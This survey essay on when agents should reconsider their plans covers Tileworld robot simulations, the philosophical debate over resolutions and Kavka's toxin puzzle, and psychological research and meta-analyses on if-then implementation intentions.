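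Suppose the robot is heading for a 12-point hole four steps away. The hole needs two tiles, which are three steps and one step from it, so its value is 12/(4 + 6 + 2), or 1. A 6-point hole now opens one step away, and the one tile it needs is one step beyond the hole. Its value is 6/(1 + 2), or 2, so the robot would choose it after deliberating. But if the margin is zero, the robot never considers the new hole, because 6 points are fewer than 12. This is the same kind of mistake Nora made when she missed the quartet. Cariani points out that some mistakes are unavoidable, because a quick test that always predicted the outcome of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary.

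Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version of the grid and replaced the filter with a timetable for reconsidering plans. A cautious agent reconsidered at every step, a bold agent only after finishing its current plan, and other agents after a fixed number of steps. Cariani prefers to call the bold agent "stubborn", since changing one's plans is often bolder. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, while the cautious agents did better when it changed very fast.

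### How much commitment pays

Pollack later repeated this work in a richer Tileworld. The original had given the robot very little to deliberate about, so it was hard to study whether extra deliberation helped. She and her colleagues gave the robot a fuel tank to keep filled, let it carry several tiles at once if it burned more fuel, and awarded extra points for tiles whose shape matched the hole. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack reports an experiment with 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. She ran each combination 51 times, for 80,000 units of simulated time, and adjusted the scores to make them comparable.

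The most committed robot seldom reconsidered a plan before finishing it, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it perceived. The most committed robot did better on average no matter how fast the world changed. Its advantage was moderate, and rose and then fell as the rate of change increased. In the slowest world, chance made the scores vary so much that the difference was not statistically significant, and in the fastest world both robots failed at nearly everything. Beyond a certain point, more commitment brought no improvement.

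Pollack explains the rise and fall in the value of commitment by two effects. When the world changes faster, more new options appear and there is less time to consider them, so ignoring them saves more time. But the robot also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so passing over a good one matters more. In her experiment, the second effect reduced the value of commitment in fast worlds without making it negative.

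This differs from the earlier finding that cautious agents win when the world changes very fast. The time planning takes may explain part of the difference. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge compared a bold agent with a cautious one that made a new plan before every move. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score possible in principle. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it once the rate of change reached about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. When each plan took four time steps, the cautious agent suffered most, since it spent that time before every move.

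### Agents that choose when to deliberate

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent, which decides as it goes along whether to deliberate. Ideally, it would deliberate only when doing so would change its intention, but it can't predict this, so it uses an estimate. It divides its average distance to all the squares on the grid by the expected number of new holes since it last deliberated. It deliberates if the hole it is heading for is farther away than the result, and otherwise keeps going.

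For example, suppose the average distance is 12 steps and the agent's hole is 5 steps away. If the agent expects that two holes have appeared, it divides 12 by 2 and gets 6, which is more than 5, so it keeps going. If it expects three, it gets 4 and stops to deliberate. The calculation is a rough guess at whether a nearer hole has appeared.

The test world was a grid 20 squares wide, and each setting had 25 trials of 15,000 time steps. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did better than the other two agents at every rate of change. As planning took longer, the adaptive agent's effectiveness came close to the bold agent's, but the adaptive agent made far fewer moves.

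The adaptive agent reconsidered more often when the world changed faster, as one would expect. It also reconsidered more often when planning took longer, whereas in Nora's example a higher cost of thinking is always a reason to reconsider less often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more holes appear and vanish while the agent is making a slow plan, so the plan is more likely to be out of date when it is ready. Nora's $8 leaves out this effect because it is based on the assumption that nothing changes while she thinks.

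These results don't show that an agent should always choose its own level of commitment. The experimenters told the adaptive agent how often holes appeared and kept that rate fixed, whereas a traveller in an unfamiliar city has to find out how quickly things change there. The experimenters also compared the adaptive agent only with the two extremes. A simpler agent that reconsidered at a fixed interval, such as every ten steps, might have done nearly as well if the designer had chosen the interval to suit the world.

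Van Zee, Icard and others have developed more strategies of this kind. They call this approach metareasoning, because the agent reasons about whether to reason. Cariani doubts that the label fits the adaptive agent. Its rule ignores how many points a hole is worth, and the agent responds only to a few conspicuous features of its surroundings. A person with good habits does much the same, so this may count in the rule's favour as an account of planning, even if the rule isn't metareasoning.

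Cariani proposes that an agent should reopen a plan when an incompatible option is much better in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. Each respect has its own threshold for how much better the option must be, and the agent compares the option only with what it has already chosen in answer to the same question. Nora can see at once what the quartet costs and how far away it is, so a large enough advantage in either would lead her to reconsider the play. Judging how much she would enjoy the quartet takes more thought, so she leaves that until she has reopened the question.

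This proposal would suit robots and people with many kinds of goals, unlike the original comparison of points. But it could produce many false alarms, because a bad concert may be very cheap. Cariani could raise the threshold for price, but then Nora would also miss some good concerts. He recommends testing the proposal against its rivals in simulations.

### From scores to norms

Whether a habit of not reconsidering serves an agent well in the long run is a factual question. Simulations are well suited to answering it because they can run the same agent through thousands of situations with and without the habit. They provide counterexamples both to the claim that an agent should reconsider whenever something changes and to the claim that more commitment is always better. They also show that the right amount of stability depends on how fast the world changes and how long planning takes.

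The results are harder to apply to people. Nobody knows where Nora's weekend would fall on a scale of change from 1 to 80. The experiments support the idea that stability saves deliberation, but each robot worked alone, so they don't test the benefits of being reliable to others, which Bratman added to his argument about the burdens of deliberation. The designers also decided what counted as success. The scores can therefore show which habit earns more points without establishing that practical rationality consists in satisfying one's desires, which Bratman assumes and Raz would deny.

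A simulation cannot answer Smart's objection either. A bold robot walks past a nearer hole because its program makes it finish what it started, without checking whether there is a good reason to follow the program this time. We can calculate how many points the robot lost on that occasion and how many it gained from the policy over the whole run. Smart and an unrestricted two-level theorist could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether a person who knew the nearer hole was better would be reasonable to walk past it.

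## Can it be rational to follow a plan one no longer prefers?

Most reasons for not reconsidering a plan concern the effort or risk of doing so. Suppose a person has reconsidered anyway and, though nothing unexpected has happened, now prefers to drop the plan. The debate about whether she can rationally carry it out has centred on two cases, and many philosophers want a different answer for each.

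### The party and the toxin

In the first case, which Bratman uses, Nora thinks on the morning of a party that it would be best to drink only one glass of wine there, and she resolves to do so. She knows that at the party she will judge it better to drink heavily, and that she will regret it later if she does. As Gold observes, a shift of judgement that a person can predict gives her no new information. Gold uses biscuits as the example to avoid the objection that the wine itself is clouding the drinker's judgement.

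It helps to add the option of staying at home, as *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (Thoma, 2017) does in a similar example about watching television. In the morning, and again the next day, Nora ranks having one glass at the party first, staying at home second and drinking heavily last. At the party, she ranks drinking heavily first, having one glass second and having stayed at home last.

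*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents the second case. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust completely will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account hours before the time for drinking, and you are then free to change your mind and not drink the toxin.

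The money is harder to get than it first looks. If at midnight you expect to collect the million and not drink the toxin, you don't intend to drink it. Nor can you plan to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, because someone who plans to drop an intention doesn't really have it. You would happily be ill for a day to become a millionaire, so you might decide that you really will drink. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. You will then have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink, and you know this now.

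You could avoid the problem by giving yourself another reason to drink. For example, you could arrange that if you don't drink, you must give all you own to your least favourite political party, or a hitman will kill you. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, as well as having a hypnotist implant the intention. Kavka allows that promising yourself to drink might help if you never released yourself from such promises, but he assumes that you sometimes do.

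Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they want, any more than they can believe whatever they want. On his view, an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the action. The billionaire has given you an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it.

### Three ways of deciding

In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) sets out two principles from Bratman's work that together make both cases difficult. According to the linking principle, you shouldn't form an intention if you now believe that you should rationally revise it when the time comes to act. According to what Bratman calls the standard view, what you should do at that time depends on how you then rank your options. If both are true, Nora can't rationally resolve in the morning to have one glass, because she knows how she will rank the options at the party.

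Sophisticated choice accepts both principles. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer at each later point, discards any plan that would require her to act against those preferences, and picks the best of what remains. Nora predicts that she would drink heavily at the party, so she discards the plan of going and having one glass. That leaves drinking heavily or staying at home, and she stays at home. Yet in the morning, during the party and on the next day, she prefers one glass at the party to an evening at home. Thoma describes this as a costly precommitment, since Nora misses the party to avoid heavy drinking, which she could have avoided while there if she had been able to resist. In the toxin case, a sophisticated chooser predicts that she won't drink the toxin, so she doesn't form the intention to drink it and gets no money.

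Resolute choice keeps the linking principle but rejects the standard view. Edward McClennen's resolute chooser works out at the start which plan she prefers, adopts it and carries it out. McClennen defends this when, at every stage, she ranks the plan's result at least as high as the result of sophisticated choice. The plan to have one glass passes this test, because at every stage Nora prefers it to staying at home. So does the plan to drink the toxin, because at every stage she would rather be ill with a million dollars than well without it.

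David Gauthier reached a similar view using an example from Hume. Two farmers would each do better by helping each other with the harvest than by working alone. But one farmer's field ripens first, and once it is harvested he would do better not to return the favour. The second farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both work alone. Gauthier argues that the first farmer would do better if he could sincerely assure the second that he will help, and that this requires a way of deliberating that would lead him to keep his word. When his turn comes, he is free to break his word only if keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had given no assurance.

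The same questions apply to resolutions. If Nora had made no resolution, she would have stayed at home, and even at the party she prefers having one glass there to staying at home. She should therefore stop at one. If she hadn't intended to drink the toxin, she would have no money, so she should drink it. According to Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Gauthier's theory implausibly implies that she should drink the toxin even if she reconsiders once the money is in the bank. Gauthier later became less sure that his theory covers temptation. He thought that people have reason to cooperate with others partly because they see others as ends in themselves, and that they don't see their own past selves this way.

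Both defences of resolute choice rely on the fact that Nora could have stayed at home. Suppose instead that the party is in her own flat. Without the resolution, she would have drunk heavily, which is what she now prefers. By her preferences at the party, keeping the resolution leaves her worse off than never having made it. So she fails Gauthier's test, and the plan fails McClennen's requirement that it do at least as well at every stage. A resolute chooser might still stop at one glass, but she would need some other justification.

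In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) keeps the linking principle and qualifies the standard view with a no-regret condition. Nora imagines looking back from "plan's end", a point after the temptation has passed. If she would then be glad to have kept her resolution and would regret having broken it, she may rationally keep it even though she now ranks the options differently. The resolution to have one glass meets this condition wherever the party is. The intention to drink the toxin doesn't, because she would regret drinking it and wouldn't regret leaving it alone.

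| Procedure | Party that Nora can skip | Party in her own flat | Toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | Stays at home | Drinks heavily | Doesn't form the intention and gets no money |
| Resolute choice, as McClennen and Gauthier defend it | Goes and has one glass | Their defence doesn't support stopping at one glass | Forms the intention, gets the million and drinks |
| No-regret condition | Goes and has one glass | Has one glass | Doesn't form the intention and gets no money |

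### Can regret explain the difference?

Bratman's verdicts are the ones most people would give. Holton objects that resolute choice gives too little weight to our agency at the time of action, as if the person were a machine locked into its plan. Once the million is in the bank, a person who is free not to drink the toxin would make herself ill for nothing by drinking it. Sophisticated choice has the opposite fault, since it lets a preference that will be gone by morning determine what a person does in the evening.

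The appeal to regret needs refinement, because someone who drinks the toxin may be delighted that she is now rich. Hinchman therefore distinguishes regret from disappointment. The drinker isn't disappointed by the result, but she regrets following through and feels like an idiot for doing so when she no longer needed to.

But if she agreed with Gauthier, she might not feel like an idiot for drinking. She might think that only someone who was really going to drink could have won the million, and be pleased to be that person. Whether she regrets drinking seems to depend partly on whether she thinks it was rational. If so, her regret can't settle the dispute between Bratman and Gauthier.

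Regret also seems unnecessary in some cases. In an example of Holton's, Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara. Whichever woman he is with, he is convinced that she is the one and vows to stay with her. As he keeps going back and forth, all three lose trust in one another. It would plainly be rational for him to choose one and stay, but he would fail Bratman's condition whatever his temperament. If he is contented by nature, he won't regret breaking his commitment, and if he is discontented, he will regret keeping it.

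People can sometimes foresee that their regret will be misguided. Hinchman imagines someone who is about to join a cult that will teach him to hate his parents. He still loves them, so he plans to spend a week showing them that he does. He knows he will regret that week for the rest of his life, but this is no reason to give up the plan.

A woman in labour may ask for an epidural despite an earlier, well-informed resolution not to have one. Thoma takes this example from Chrisoula Andreou and suggests that what the woman wants during labour may reflect what she truly cares about better than her resolution does. Suppose that once the pain has faded, she would regret having asked, and would have been glad if she had held out. Bratman's condition would then support the resolution, though she may have been right to abandon it.

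The timing of regret matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Massimo, who can have a long massage soon or a shorter one later. Like many people, he cares more about future pleasures than past ones. If he takes the long massage, he will regret it during the period when it is over and the short one would still have been ahead. Once both dates have passed, he may be glad he chose the long one. Bratman can reply that only regret at plan's end counts, but then he has to say when a plan ends.

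Nora may also find the condition hard to apply at the party. Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, points out that tempted people are often confident that giving in will make them very happy, and that sometimes they are right. He adds that people can break a decision without revising it. If Nora had resolved only to avoid drinking enough to spoil the next day, she could tell herself before each glass that this one wouldn't spoil it. She wouldn't expect to regret drinking it, because she wouldn't think she was departing from her plan.

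These examples suggest that Bratman's condition is too strict in some cases and too permissive or hard to use in others. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, argues that meeting the condition is not enough even in a toxin case. Suppose you have to give an important lecture tomorrow afternoon, and the toxin won't take effect until that night. If you reconsider whether to drink it, the distraction will harm your preparation, which will be worse for you than the illness. You now expect to regret not drinking, because you would regret the reconsidering that led to it. You don't expect to regret drinking, because you will have kept your mind on the lecture. The intention therefore meets both parts of Bratman's condition. Yet Hinchman, who had earlier thought otherwise, thinks you still can't form it, just as you couldn't in the original case.

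Hinchman argues that your lack of regret would have nothing to do with the toxin, because you would feel the same about almost anything you had to do to protect your concentration. He proposes that a person who forms an intention must expect not to regret having trusted her earlier self on this particular matter. To deal with cases like the cult, he adds that a later self's regret counts only if she can appreciate the point of the plan. This excludes the cult member, but a person's actual future feelings then no longer decide the question. We have to know which regrets are fair, and that requires some idea of which plans were worth keeping.

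Holton relies less on regret. He imagines a perverse god who provides the necessities of life only to people who intend to undergo pointless suffering later. Holton argues that in such a world it would be rational to train yourself and your children not to reconsider these intentions, and that you could form them after this training. Hinchman replies that you would still foresee feeling like an idiot for following through. Holton defends only not reconsidering, so his argument doesn't imply that someone who has already reconsidered should drink the toxin.

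### Bratman's revised answer

Bratman later tried to explain why future regret should matter to a person now. In *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014), he argued that expecting to regret giving in can make it rational to keep a resolution, and that it does so through the person's standpoint at the time of temptation. His essay on self-governance over time develops this argument further.

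The essay starts from a dilemma. If Nora keeps her resolution at the party, she acts against her present evaluation, so she seems not to govern herself at that moment. If she gives in, she breaks the connection between her earlier and later intentions that self-governance over time requires on Bratman's plan-theoretic model. Either way, she seems not to govern herself over time, although will-power is usually considered a prime example of such self-governance.

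One solution would be for Nora to notice that her evaluation at the party differs from her evaluations before and after it, and to adjust it to match them. Bratman objects that while she is tempted, she thinks the other evaluations are mistaken, so she has no obvious reason to defer to them. This reasoning would also give the resolution itself no role. Alternatively, the resolution might represent where she really stands while her present evaluation doesn't, but this leaves unexplained why the resolution should take priority.

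Bratman answers that a third element can give it priority. Governing her own life over time is one of the things Nora cares about for their own sake, which Bratman calls ends. Together with her resolution, this end can change what her standpoint at the party favours on the whole. Since she evaluates her options in light of what matters to her, her evaluation can then shift back towards having one glass. If it does, she keeps her resolution and acts in line with her present evaluation.

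The end has two unusual features. First, it is conditional. It applies only when Nora is carrying out a plan over time and her standpoint would support a choice that continues the plan. If she were instead trying to have as much self-governance as possible, she would have a reason never to take a nap. Second, it is reflexive, because the standpoint that has to support this choice includes the end itself.

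Simple numbers, which are not Bratman's, can illustrate how this works, though it can sound circular. Suppose that, without the end, Nora's concerns at the party give heavy drinking a weight of 10 and stopping at one glass a weight of 7. If the end would add 5 to stopping, stopping would have 12, more than the 10 for heavy drinking, so the condition is met, the end applies, and her standpoint favours one glass. If the end would add only 2, stopping would have 9, so the condition fails and her standpoint favours heavy drinking.

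So the revised answer doesn't always support will-power. If Nora's other concerns outweigh the end, she can give in and still govern herself at that moment, though she loses some self-governance over time.

Bratman argues that the end doesn't favour drinking the toxin, although that too would carry out an earlier intention. He holds that the plan for getting the money, like the plan for the party, implicitly extends to the person's later reflections on what she did. A person who kept to one glass approves of that the next day, but a person who drank the toxin regrets it, so drinking doesn't fit with her later attitudes in the way that self-governance over time requires. Bratman doesn't think it enough to reply that the illness outweighs the end, because if the end can outweigh more wine, it could presumably sometimes outweigh a day's illness.

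Regret therefore still separates the two cases, and most of the earlier difficulties return. Gauthier's follower, who is pleased to have drunk, seems to satisfy Bratman's requirement. It is also unclear why every plan must include the planner's later judgment of it. Someone might plan only as far as the afternoon, and Bratman would still want to say that she should not drink the toxin.

### Is it just another preference?

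A critic could say that Bratman has only given Nora one more preference. If she cares about self-governance enough to prefer stopping at one glass, she isn't following a plan she no longer prefers. This is largely true, and Bratman could accept it, since he set out to show how will-power can agree with a person's present evaluation. But her resolution still makes a difference. A guest with the same concerns who had never resolved to stop at one glass might reasonably go on drinking, because the guest's concern for self-governance would have no earlier plan to support.

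Bratman also denies that the end is an arbitrary addition. In his 2018 collection, he calls it "rationally self-sustaining" and compares it to the concern with other people's good or ill will that, according to Peter Strawson, lies behind attitudes such as resentment. If he is right, a planner who reflects on the end will find support for keeping it, but it doesn't follow that someone who lacks the end is making a mistake.

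Jordan Howard Sobel and Wlodek Rabinowicz had already suggested that a person might value steadfastness, or come to prefer an option because she had planned on it. Bratman rejects these proposals as they stand because they seem to rest on a concern for mere mental tidiness over time. He also considers Thomas Kelly's idea that people can sensibly want to keep their past efforts from being in vain, but Nora may have put no effort into her resolution beyond making it. Bratman says that self-governance involves more than consistency over time and is plausibly worth wanting.

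The extra value is harder to identify at the party. Suppose Nora drinks heavily because her standpoint at that moment favours it. She governs herself then, as she did in the morning, but she lacks a connection between the two. A critic may say that this connection is the same tidiness Bratman wanted to avoid. Bratman's best reply is that the connection makes her conduct something she does "together" with herself over time. This explains why a person might care about the connection, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't.

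### Thoma's dilemma

Thoma's objection concerns the standard for judging whether giving in is irrational. Rational choice theorists usually assume that a person is instrumentally rational if she acts well by her own preferences over outcomes, but in a case of temptation those preferences change. The way of deliberating that is best by Nora's morning preferences stops her at one glass, while the one that is best by her preferences at the party lets her drink more. If she has to deliberate in whichever way is best by her own preferences, then at the party this standard favours giving in.

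Gauthier tried to avoid this by appealing to what he called vanishing-point preferences. Even while Nora wants more wine tonight, she may prefer to stop at one glass at next month's party. He thought the best policy was to act on such preferences on every occasion. Thoma replies that a policy of stopping at one glass at every party except tonight's would suit Nora even better. Instrumental rationality does not require her to treat similar occasions alike.

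Thoma also rejects McClennen's appeal to cooperation between earlier and later selves. If the selves are separate agents, she argues, the self at the party never agreed to anything. That self is like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field without being asked. It might be nice to return the favour, but he isn't irrational if he doesn't. If the selves are one agent, that agent has changed her mind, and there is no reason to honour an agreement that the other party no longer wants. Similarly, a farmer who promised to help his neighbour shouldn't insist on helping after the neighbour has decided to work alone.

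We could instead say that Nora's preferences at the party misrepresent what she cares about. Thoma thinks this often fits real temptation better, but then we don't need Gauthier's or McClennen's argument. If what Nora cares about has favoured one glass all along, she should stop drinking because heavy drinking is a poor way to get what she cares about. If what she cares about has really changed, we still face the original problem.

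Thoma allows one exception, when Nora's underlying concerns don't settle how she should rank the options, so that her morning ranking and her party ranking are both permissible. She would then have a reason to pick one and stick to it, because switching could leave her with a worse result on either ranking, such as an evening at home.

### What the parties still dispute

Whether Nora should stop at one glass depends on facts that the usual version of the example leaves out. If her deeper concerns favour one glass throughout, everyone in the debate can agree that she should stop, except those who treat her preferences at the party as the final standard. If she has a strong enough end of governing herself over time, Bratman and Thoma can again agree about what she should do, though they may still disagree about whether rational planners are under any pressure to have that end.

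The hardest case is one in which Nora's concerns really change for the evening and she cares little about governing herself over time. Thoma's argument then gives no ground for calling her instrumentally irrational if she keeps drinking. Bratman can say that she governs herself less well over time, but not that her standpoint at the party requires her to stop. McClennen would still say she should stop if the alternative had been a dull evening at home, because at every stage she prefers going to the party and stopping to staying home. The dispute is about whether that preference gives her a reason to stop once she is at the party and could do better still by having another glass.

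Gauthier and Kavka would probably still disagree about the toxin case if they knew more about the person's concerns. Gauthier judges an action by the way of deliberating that leads to it, and people who deliberate as he recommends get the million. Kavka looks at the reasons for the action itself, and by the afternoon there is no reason to drink the toxin. If he is right, a perfectly rational person who believes the truth about the offer will leave without the money, while someone who is less rational or mistaken may get it.

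## Does planning change what people do?

Even if Nora ought to stop at one glass, resolving in the morning to do so may not make her more likely to stop. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether planning affects what people do. Most study the effect of deciding in advance when, where and how to act on a goal one already has, which is simpler than a resolution.

Having a goal is often not enough to make people act on it. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened the intentions of randomly chosen participants and then compared their behaviour with that of the other participants. On average, the treatment strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. According to Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015), in *Promoting the translation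 of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, the gap between intention and behaviour is largely due to people who are strongly committed but still fail to act.

### Goals and if-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes two kinds of intention. A goal intention has the form "I intend to reach X." An implementation intention, or if-then plan, has the form "If situation Y arises, I will do Z." *Setting One's Mind on Action* (Gollwitzer, 2015) gives the example of a person who has the goal intention of completing a writing project. She adds the implementation intention that whenever she sits down at her computer, she will immediately continue her manuscript.

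The goal intention and the if-then plan are both intentions in Bratman's sense. The goal intention alone is a partial plan that leaves open when and where the writer will write, and the if-then plan fills in some of this. Because the if-then plan covers every occasion she sits down, it is also a policy. If Nora booked her flight and then decided to order a cab at six on Sunday, she would have an if-then plan for a single occasion. In both cases the if-then plan serves the goal, so if the airline cancels the flight, Nora no longer has a reason to order a cab at six.

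Gollwitzer (2014), in *Weakness of the will*, recommends if-then plans to people who have trouble keeping their resolutions. They can decide calmly beforehand how to handle a difficult moment, instead of relying on willpower when it comes. For instance, Nora could plan to ask for water if anyone at the party offers to refill her glass.

In a typical experiment, all participants have the same goal, and half also form an if-then plan. The difference between the groups shows what the plan adds to the goal.

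### Noticing the moment to act

Gollwitzer proposes that if-then plans work in two ways. A person who has thought about a particular situation notices it more easily when it arises. She has also linked the situation to a response, so she can start that response with little further deliberation.

Wieber and colleagues describe an experiment on noticing in which people had the goal of collecting a food coupon on their way from the laboratory to the cafeteria. Some also planned when, where and how they would do it. Before setting off, they all had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Five of the words described the place in the plan. People recognise a word faster when the idea is already active in their minds, and the planners were faster with these five. Later, 80 per cent of the planners collected the coupon, compared with 50 per cent of the others.

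When the researchers took the speed of recognition into account, planning no longer made a significant difference to who collected the coupon, as we would expect if the plan worked by keeping the place in mind. But they controlled only who made a plan, not how strongly people kept the place in mind. People who cared more about the coupon may have both recognised the words faster and remembered to stop for it.

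Other tests don't depend on this kind of analysis. According to Parks-Stamm, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), people are better at finding a figure hidden in a complex drawing if they have named that figure in an if-then plan. They also respond faster to a planned cue without making more false responses to similar ones, so they aren't just quicker to respond to everything. Wieber and colleagues report an experiment in which people heard different words in each ear and had to attend to only one ear. They did worse when words from their plan came through the other ear, because the planned cue attracted their attention even though they were supposed to ignore it.

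### Starting without further deliberation

To test the link between cue and response, researchers asked people to tell words from non-words as fast as they could. Some planned to press the button especially fast when they saw the non-word "avenda". The others spent 30 seconds getting familiar with it, so that familiarity alone couldn't explain a difference. In the next test, a string of letters appeared for 17 milliseconds before each item, too briefly for people to notice. When that string was "avenda", the planners recognised the word "press" faster. The unnoticed cue had apparently brought the response to mind.

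If people can start a planned response without much deliberation, they should be able to do so while busy with something else. In another experiment, people tracked a moving target while pressing a key for some symbols and not for others. Those who had planned a response to one particular symbol responded to it faster and tracked the target just as well. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997), in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, found a similar effect in conversation. People who had planned when to argue against a speaker's prejudiced remarks did so closer to the moments they had chosen.

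Not every test has found that planning changes what people do. Sas, Hamilton and Hagger (2022), in *The Best Laid Plans*, had 142 students press a key when a number appeared on the screen but not when a letter did. Each student drew a "critical number" from a set of cards that all bore the number 5. One group planned to respond faster to this number and recited the plan ten times, while the other group wrote the number down five times. Sas and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and found no effect of the plan on reaction times. A study of this size would probably have detected a fairly large effect but could easily have missed a small one.

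"Automatic" may also be too strong a word for what the planners do. Pressing a key is so easy that people may have attention to spare for it even while they track a target. Wieber and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on remembering to do something later, in which people with if-then plans remembered more often but were slower at whatever they were doing in the meantime. This suggests they used some of their attention to watch for the cue. A plan may reduce deliberation at the moment of action but still take some effort to keep in mind.

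### Brain recordings

Wieber and colleagues also review the few studies that recorded brain activity. In one, people who were afraid of spiders looked at pictures of them while scalp electrodes recorded their brain waves. Those who had formed an if-then plan felt less distress and showed a smaller P100, a wave that appears about a tenth of a second after a picture and is usually larger for upsetting ones. A response this early leaves little time for deliberate self-control. In another study, children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) were better at holding back a key press when they had a plan, and a later wave, the P300, changed along with their performance.

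One brain-imaging study suggests that if-then plans can improve performance without extra effort. People worked on a task while also watching for occasional targets that called for a different response. With if-then plans, they caught more of the targets, but activity didn't increase in a network of frontal and parietal regions associated with effortful control. When a target appeared, the planners showed more activity in the middle of the frontmost part of the brain, and the size of this difference corresponded to the improvement in their performance.

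These results fit both of Gollwitzer's mechanisms. They are less informative than the behavioural tests because there are so few of them and activity in a brain region can have several explanations. The fear study also concerns how people feel about a picture, which is quite different from whether they carry out an ordinary plan.

### How large is the effect?

Researchers compare results from different experiments by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. They call the result d, or g after a small correction. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people would do what they intended without an if-then plan. If performance is normally distributed and everyone above a fixed level succeeds, an if-then plan with an effect of 0.65 would raise that number to 74.

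*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) found that average effect in 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) analysed 642 tests. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions* reports their average effect as 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour alone. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an average effect of 0.31 for children with a mean age under 13, based on 42 studies with 12,957 participants.

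| Analysis | Effect | People out of 100 who act, if 50 would without the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 94 tests | 0.65 | 74 |
| Sheeran and colleagues, 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 64 |
| The same, behaviour only | 0.27 | 61 |
| The same, all outcomes, after a strong correction for publication bias | 0.15 | 56 |
| Breitwieser and Reinelt, 42 studies of children | 0.31 | 62 |
| The same, after one correction for small-study effects | 0.15 | 56 |

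The average effect in the analysis of 642 tests is much lower than the one from 2006. A likely reason is that newer studies tend to find smaller effects. Breitwieser and Reinelt observed this trend in the studies of children, and suggest that study designs, participants or publication practices may have changed. The analysis of 642 tests also included effects on thoughts and feelings, but this doesn't explain its lower average, because the estimate for behaviour alone is lower still.

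A meta-analysis of earlier meta-analyses produced an estimate of 0.54. But combining meta-analyses doesn't remove a bias they share, and there is good reason to suspect that these share one.

### Missing studies

Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. It matters most for small studies, where only a large difference is statistically significant. If journals publish mainly significant results, the small studies they publish will overstate the effect.

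Statisticians can estimate how much missing studies change the average effect, but different methods give different results. Trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical studies to balance a lopsided pattern in the results, lowers the average for the 642 tests only from 0.36 to 0.35. A robust Bayesian analysis, which combines several models of how studies might go missing, lowers it to 0.15. That figure covers all outcomes, so the corrected effect on behaviour alone could be different.

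Breitwieser and Reinelt's estimate for children also depended on the correction used. One correction reduced it to 0.15, while several others left it between 0.35 and 0.39. The estimate was 0.18 without the outliers, one of which was an effect of 2.85. However, 36 of their 52 results were not statistically significant, so null results evidently are published in this field.

When they left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the average rose to about 0.5, which they take to mean that better studies find larger effects. This is only mildly reassuring, because just two of the 52 results had a low risk of bias. Most of the others that remained were rated as having "some concerns", mainly because the researchers hadn't registered their outcomes and analyses in advance. Without registration, it is easier to report only the analyses that found an effect.

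If-then plans probably have some effect on average, but the evidence doesn't support the original estimate of 0.65. For behaviour, the true average may well be less than half that.

### What people do and what they report

Many experimenters rely on people's own reports of what they did. Someone who has told a researcher exactly when she will exercise may be embarrassed to admit that she didn't, or may remember her plan better than what she actually did. Da Silva, São-João and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of implementation intentions on physical activity practice in adults*, warn that people tend to overstate how much they exercise for reasons like these. In more than half of the studies they reviewed, the researchers named the lack of objective measurement as a main limitation.

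Planning seems to have larger effects on outcomes people report themselves than on outcomes researchers measure objectively. Wang, Wang and Gai (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, cite an earlier review of planning and health in which effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 for self-reported outcomes and from 0.14 to 0.37 for objective ones. Their own analysis found averages of 0.40 and 0.27 respectively, but with so few studies the difference was not statistically significant.

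Asking someone about her plans may also change what she does. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2016) pooled 116 tests of whether people's behavior changes when they are simply asked if they intend or expect to do something. The average effect size was 0.24, or 0.15 after a correction for missing studies. Researchers who compare planners with people who weren't asked anything could therefore mistake the effect of the question for the effect of the plan.

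### Flu shots, elections and the gym

Trials outside the laboratory avoid much of this problem when they use official records. In 2011 Katherine Milkman and her colleagues reported on 3,272 employees of an American company that offered free flu shots at work. All received a letter with the times and places of the clinics. In the control group, 33.1 per cent got the shot. The rate was 4.2 percentage points higher among employees whose letter also invited them to write down the date and time they would go. It was 1.5 points higher among those invited to write down only the date, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

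The more specific prompt had an effect of only about 0.11 by the conversion used above. But it cost almost nothing to print, and it led to roughly one extra vaccination for every 24 letters.

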